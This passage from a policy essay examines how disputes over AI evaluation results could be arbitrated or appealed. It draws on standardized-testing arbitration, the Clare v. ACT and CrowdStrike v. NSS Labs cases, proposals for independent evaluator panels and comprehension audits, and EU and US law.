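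Other parts of the procedure suit AI evaluations less well. The arbitrator does not have to give reasons, and both sides must keep the outcome confidential. Confidentiality may help a candidate who wants to keep an accusation private. But if an arbitrator corrects an AI result, the recipients of the original need to know, and other evaluators could learn from the mistake. An AI evaluation contract should require a short public statement of what the arbitrator decided and why, leaving out test questions and trade secrets.

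### What the arbitrator may decide

The standard of review defines what the arbitrator may decide, and it often determines who wins. Under the College Board's 2020 terms, the arbitrator considers only whether the College Board acted in good faith in following its own process. The arbitrator decides from documents alone, and the student cannot submit anything she did not give the College Board's internal panel in time.

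The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the MCAT medical school entrance exam, sets a somewhat broader standard in *Investigation Procedures, Final Report, Arbitration, and Additional Actions*. Its arbitrator also works from written submissions, but decides only whether the AAMC acted reasonably and in good faith in making its decision. This standard gives the examinee a better chance, because an agency can follow every step of its process and still reach an unreasonable decision.

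FSBPT's arbitrator goes further and decides the complaint itself, ruling for the side whose claim is more likely to be true (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard).

Suppose an evaluator marks 92 of a model's 200 answers correct, for a score of 46%. The developer shows that the automatic grader rejected another 30 correct answers because of their format, so the score should be 61%. The evaluator refuses to change the score. Its written procedure requires only a check of 20 randomly chosen answers, and it carried out that check honestly and happened to find no errors.

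| Standard of review | Used by | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evaluator follow its process in good faith? | College Board, 2020 | The evaluator wins, and the score stays at 46% |
| Was its decision reasonable and in good faith? | AAMC | The developer probably wins, because ignoring 30 proven errors is unreasonable |
| Is the complaint right on the evidence? | FSBPT | The developer wins, and the score becomes 61% |

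The last two standards give different answers when the dispute is about judgement. Suppose an evaluator counts a run as cheating because the model downloaded a program's source code. The arbitrator thinks it slightly more likely than not that the rules allowed this, but can see why someone would disagree. The developer wins if the arbitrator relies on his own view, but loses if he asks only whether the evaluator's decision was reasonable.

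Arbitrators have good reason to defer to the evaluator on questions of judgement. The evaluator probably knows more about testing, and a rich developer could otherwise contest every judgement in a report until the evaluator gave in. But there is little reason to defer on an arithmetical mistake or a wrong setting, because an expert can check these directly. A contract could let the arbitrator correct provable errors of fact but overturn the evaluator's judgements only if they are unreasonable.

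A narrow standard also makes an agency's record hard to interpret. Even if ACT wins as often as FairTest suggests, its wins would not show its decisions were usually right, because ACT can win by showing that it acted reasonably.

The AAMC's procedure also lets the examinee see a draft of the investigation report and ask for arbitration if she thinks it describes the matter unfairly or if the two sides cannot agree on the wording. An AI developer and its evaluator could use the same procedure for a disputed sentence in a draft, though the evaluator should not need the developer's agreement to publish.

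### Clare v. ACT

Test takers have argued that arbitration clauses are unfair because they cannot negotiate them. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, considered this argument in *Brendan Clare vs. ACT, Inc* (2020). The decision is not binding on other courts.

Clare took the ACT three times. In April 2018, during his last year of school, ACT questioned his second and third scores. They were much higher than his first, and on both tests an unusually large number of his answers matched another examinee's. He sent documents to support the scores, but ACT's panel decided in June that there was substantial evidence against them. He could still cancel the scores, take a private retest or go to arbitration.

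Clare chose the retest, and his new score was close enough to confirm the old ones. ACT closed the case in early August. It had treated his scores as valid throughout and had not told any college about the review.

He and his mother then sued. They claimed that ACT had been grossly negligent in handling and timing the review, and that it had broken New Jersey's consumer fraud law. His mother wanted compensation for $1,260 of tutoring before the retest.

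ACT replied that the contract required arbitration. The contract had two arbitration clauses. The first covered a decision to cancel scores, and let the arbitrator decide only whether ACT had acted reasonably and in good faith. The student had to pay $200 towards the filing fee, which ACT would refund if he won, and he could not receive damages. The second clause covered most other disputes, including those over how ACT reported scores.

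The trial judge refused to enforce either clause. He found them "unconscionable", meaning too unfair to enforce, because Clare was a minor when he agreed to them and, as the judge read them, they left Clare no remedy.

The appeal court reversed this decision. It agreed that Clare had been offered the contract on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, but held that this and his age were not enough to make the clauses unenforceable. He had had plenty of time to read the terms, which clearly stated that he was giving up his right to a judge or jury. The trial judge had also misread the remedies. An arbitrator could have ordered ACT to restore cancelled scores under the clause covering them, and could award direct damages under the general clause, which applied to Clare's claims.

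The court did not decide whether ACT had been negligent. Clare had already shown that his scores were sound, but he would have to start again before an arbitrator to get compensation for the review.

An AI developer would have a harder time arguing that an arbitration clause was unfair, because it has lawyers and usually more bargaining power than the evaluator. A developer should pay closer attention to the limits on damages. ACT's general clause excluded "consequential" damages, which would probably include most of what a developer loses when a wrong result delays a release.

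### Proposals for AI disputes

Kalkar and colleagues propose two bodies for disputes between IVOs and the companies they assess. An arbitration authority would settle disputes over access to information, and a "skilled IVO panel" would review contested findings.

Suppose an IVO wants a company's server logs and the company offers a summary instead. The IVO would record what it needs, why, and how the gap affects its assessment. The company would explain its objection and propose an alternative. If they still disagreed, the authority would decide whether the summary was good enough, and its decision would be final and legally binding. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets online platforms propose other ways to meet a data request.

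A company that disputed the IVO's findings would submit its reasons, and the skilled panel would examine the technical questions. The panel would consist of one or more IVOs that took no part in the original evaluation, and it could run further tests. Kalkar and colleagues describe its conclusion as an independent opinion and do not say it would be binding. They want regulators, courts and customers to treat all IVO findings as evidence and decide for themselves how to act on them.

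This division seems sensible because a lawyer can often decide whether a request for logs is proportionate, but is less likely to know whether a test measures hacking ability. But some disputes would need both bodies. If a developer says a score is wrong and the proof is in logs it will not release, the panel may have to wait for the arbitration authority.

Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for the panel, retests and repeat evaluations from a "protected reserve" within a fund to which companies must contribute. The fund's administrator would choose the panel, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its work. A small IVO could then defend a finding without paying for the review, and a company could not block the review by refusing to pay. But if a company could dispute every finding at no extra cost, it might exhaust the reserve. Kalkar and colleagues would release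 money only for documented reasons, though they do not say how strong those reasons must be.

The panel might also not be fully neutral. Under the proposal, IVOs would compete for assignments, and reviews of their past work would affect who got them. Panel members could gain from finding fault with a rival, or they could go easy on it because it might later review their work. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and that much of it overlaps with the staff of the leading AI companies. Adding a statistician or a security expert from another field would help.

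*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to appeal a different kind of evaluation. Auditors would question AI researchers about a piece of their work, much as examiners question a doctoral student, to check that people still understand what AI systems have helped to build. If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work until it fixed the problem.

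The team could comment on the draft report and then appeal to an audit review board. The board would examine the notes or recording of the original meeting and usually hear from both the team and the auditors. It could order a new audit by different auditors, but Bodkin and colleagues strongly encourage the board to rely mainly on the original meeting, because a team that gets a second meeting can study for it.

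A developer can likewise retrain its model before a second test. But unlike the board, which cannot question the researchers as they were a month ago, an AI evaluator can retest a frozen copy of the original model.

Any restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. Otherwise, a team could fail the evaluation, appeal and release the system before the board met. But a team that failed because of an evaluation error would also have to wait, so the board would need to act quickly.

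The table compares the proposals. FSBPT's arbitration is included as an example of a procedure that already exists.

| | FSBPT's arbitrator | Kalkar and colleagues' two bodies | Bodkin and colleagues' review board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | One arbitrator; the parties may bring experts | Qualified evaluators for findings; not specified for access | Depends on who serves as the board |
| Independence | No ties to either side | A neutral authority; a panel that took no part in the evaluation | A regulator, an accrediting body or an internal team |
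| Secrecy | Only lawyers and independent experts see the questions | Each body sees only what its case requires | The audit report is as confidential as the work it covers |
| Cost | Shared, but FSBPT pays the arbitrator if the candidate wins | The reserve pays for the panel | Not specified |
| Delay | Deadlines for most steps | No deadline for a decision | No deadline for a decision; restrictions continue |

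Kalkar and colleagues' panel is the most promising of these for a technical dispute, as long as its members have no stake in the result. The review board would be much less convincing if the company used its own staff, as Bodkin and colleagues allow for internal audits. Neither proposal has been properly tested, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions they describe do not yet exist.

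### Appeal rights in law

The EU's AI Act gives some companies a right of appeal. Article 44, as adopted in 2024, requires an appeal procedure for decisions by the notified bodies that assess high-risk systems, including decisions on certificates. It doesn't specify who hears the appeal or how long it may take, and Annex VII has no appeal procedure.

Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the procedural rights that companies already have under EU rules on product safety checks. A regulator that acts against a company must state its exact grounds and, unless the matter is urgent, first give the company at least ten working days to respond. These rights apply only to regulators' decisions, so a developer cannot use them to appeal against a private evaluator's report.

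Evaluators that certify products may also follow ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for certification bodies. It requires a documented process for complaints and appeals, and the people who decide an appeal must not have worked on the disputed certification. An evaluator that only publishes benchmark scores does not have to follow this standard, though it could adopt the same rule.

The American state laws mostly regulate who may audit and how. In California, an IVO can lose its designation under SB 813. A companion law requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and lets individuals report misconduct by a registered auditor, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* page. These measures may discourage careless work, but removing an auditor from a list does not correct its report.

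In Illinois, a developer that disagrees with its compulsory audit should object while the auditor is still drafting the report, because the 30-day publication deadline leaves little time afterwards. If the dispute is unresolved by the deadline, the developer can publish its objection alongside the report.

Under the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal proposal released in June 2026, licensed IVOs would audit the most advanced models twice a year. Kalkar and colleagues report that the Act would protect these IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. A small IVO could then report unfavourable results without fear of bankruptcy. But a developer harmed by a merely careless audit could not sue, so the law would need to provide another way to correct the result.

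### CrowdStrike v. NSS Labs

If the parties have not agreed on a procedure, a developer may go to court to stop the evaluator from publishing. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tried this in 2017 after a dispute with NSS Labs, which tested security products.

*CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, explains how the dispute began. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS to test its Falcon software privately. After CrowdStrike complained that the tests were inaccurate, NSS did more testing. While they were discussing a third round, NSS announced that it would also test Falcon publicly. NSS obtained the software through another company, without CrowdStrike's consent.

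CrowdStrike sued on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS was due to present its results at a large security conference. It claimed that NSS had broken their contract, interfered with CrowdStrike's contract with the other company and misused trade secrets. It asked for an emergency order to stop publication.

The court refused because it found none of these claims likely to justify such an order. The contract barred NSS from using confidential information from the private test in a public one, but the court was not convinced that NSS had done so. The report described how well Falcon dealt with various threats but revealed no trade secrets.

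The judge also thought that an order would harm NSS more than a refusal would harm CrowdStrike. If the report was wrong, CrowdStrike could publish its own evidence, and the public would learn how far to trust NSS. But NSS's business would be in danger if any company that questioned its methods could block a report. NSS also could not easily make up for a delay, because technology moves fast and people would lose interest in a report on old products.

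TechTarget's *CrowdStrike responds to NSS Labs lawsuit over product testing* reports that NSS published the results on 14 February. According to SearchSecurity, NSS gave Falcon a "caution" rating.

The two companies settled more than two years later. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that NSS retracted the result and apologised. NSS said the test was incomplete and Falcon had not been properly configured with its prevention features switched on.

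NSS made this admission as part of a confidential settlement of two lawsuits, so it is not a neutral finding. The settlement also removed CrowdStrike from a separate case in which NSS accused several security companies of unfairly restricting who could test their products. NSS may have had reasons to apologise that were unrelated to the test, but it did name a specific fault that would have made the result unfair to CrowdStrike.

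The judge had described NSS's data as "likely true", but he had only limited evidence and a few days to decide whether to stop publication. He was probably right to refuse, even though NSS's result was wrong. Courts would do a lot of damage if they blocked reports whenever a company claimed an error, and many such claims would be false.

Public rebuttal was a weak remedy for CrowdStrike because customers heard two companies contradict each other and most could not check which was right. An independent expert with access to the settings could probably have determined within days whether the prevention features were on. NSS could then have corrected the report while people were still using it to choose products.

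An agreement to use such an expert would have to cover public tests as well as private ones. That is difficult when the evaluator obtains the product without the developer's help, as many testers of publicly available AI models do. A benchmark operator could solve this by publishing a standing offer to any developer whose models it tests to let an independent expert settle disputes about certain errors.

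### When the developer has replaced the model

A procedure that works well for a person could also be too slow for an AI model, because the developer could release two newer models before it ends. Leading AI laboratories release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If a physical therapy candidate and FSBPT used all the time they were allowed, about 125 days could pass before the candidate applied for arbitration. Clare's case took more than three months without an arbitrator.

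By then, the developer may have withdrawn the old model and all its customers may have moved to the new one, so correcting the old score would not change what anyone buys. The arbitrator should continue if someone still uses the old model, if a court needs to know what that model could do, or if money depends on the result. The arbitrator also has good reason to continue if the evaluator will use the same test on the next model, because the fault could happen again. Otherwise, the evaluator can mark the result as disputed and unresolved, and both sides can save the expense of continuing.

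If the arbitration continues, the arbitrator must judge the model that the evaluator tested. The arbitrator should disregard scores from later versions and, if necessary, order a retest of the frozen copy. The award should specify the exact version it covers, so that nobody can use it to advertise a different one.

The College Board's rule against new evidence would usefully keep out scores from a model that did not exist when the evaluator made its decision. But applied strictly, it would also exclude a server log that a developer found a week late. A better rule would exclude evidence about later versions of the model but admit late evidence about the original test if the party had a good reason for the delay.

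To finish before the next release, the parties need to make most of the arrangements before the test. They can name an arbitrator and a technical expert in the contract and agree on who will store the frozen copy. A timetable like this one would then be realistic for a simple dispute:

| Days after the evaluator delivers the result | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both sides preserve the frozen copy, answers and logs |
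| 7 | The developer submits its objection and evidence |
| 14 | The evaluator replies or corrects the result |
| 14–28 | The expert checks the records and, if necessary, retests the frozen copy |
| 35 | The arbitrator issues the award |

A hard dispute over what a test measures may take longer. The arbitrator could first correct any factual errors and leave the rest for later. If the evaluator doubts a good result, the roles in the timetable reverse, and the developer gets a week to reply.

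### The status of a result during a dispute

Even this timetable takes up more than half of a two-month release cycle, so people will be relying on a disputed result for most of the time that they care about the model. The rule on how to treat that result until the arbitrators decide can matter more than their award.

Practice varies on whether a result stands while it is disputed. ACT normally keeps reporting a questioned score as valid. Under its 2020 terms, the College Board puts such scores on hold, and the AAMC may do the same. The court let NSS publish its results. Bodkin and colleagues propose keeping a failed audit in force.

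ACT's rule keeps a score valid during a dispute. This protects a student who may be innocent, and a college suffers only a little if it admits her by mistake. The same rule would be riskier for a score that suggests an AI model isn't dangerous. Suppose a model scored low on a test about biological weapons only because of its safeguards. The developer could use that score to justify releasing the model while the dispute continued. The evaluator should suspend the score until someone has tested the model properly.

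A worrying hazard finding should stay in force during arbitration, with the developer's objection beside it. If an objection suspended the finding, a developer could object, release the model and lose the arbitration a month later with little consequence. For an ordinary benchmark, where a temporary error does less harm, the evaluator can leave the score up and mark it as disputed.

The side that the temporary rule favours has a reason to delay. A developer with a flattering benchmark score may be slow to hand over its logs, and an evaluator that does not want to admit a mistake may be slow to answer an objection. The contract should specify what happens if either misses a deadline. The developer's objection could lapse if it is late, and a benchmark score could be taken down until a late evaluator replies. A hazard finding should stay in place, since the evaluator's lateness does not make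 the model safer, but the arbitrator could appoint someone else to finish the work at the evaluator's expense.

The arbitrator also needs the power to change a result's status quickly. A developer that can show on day 2 that the evaluator tested the wrong model should not have to wait until day 35 for the warning to be removed.
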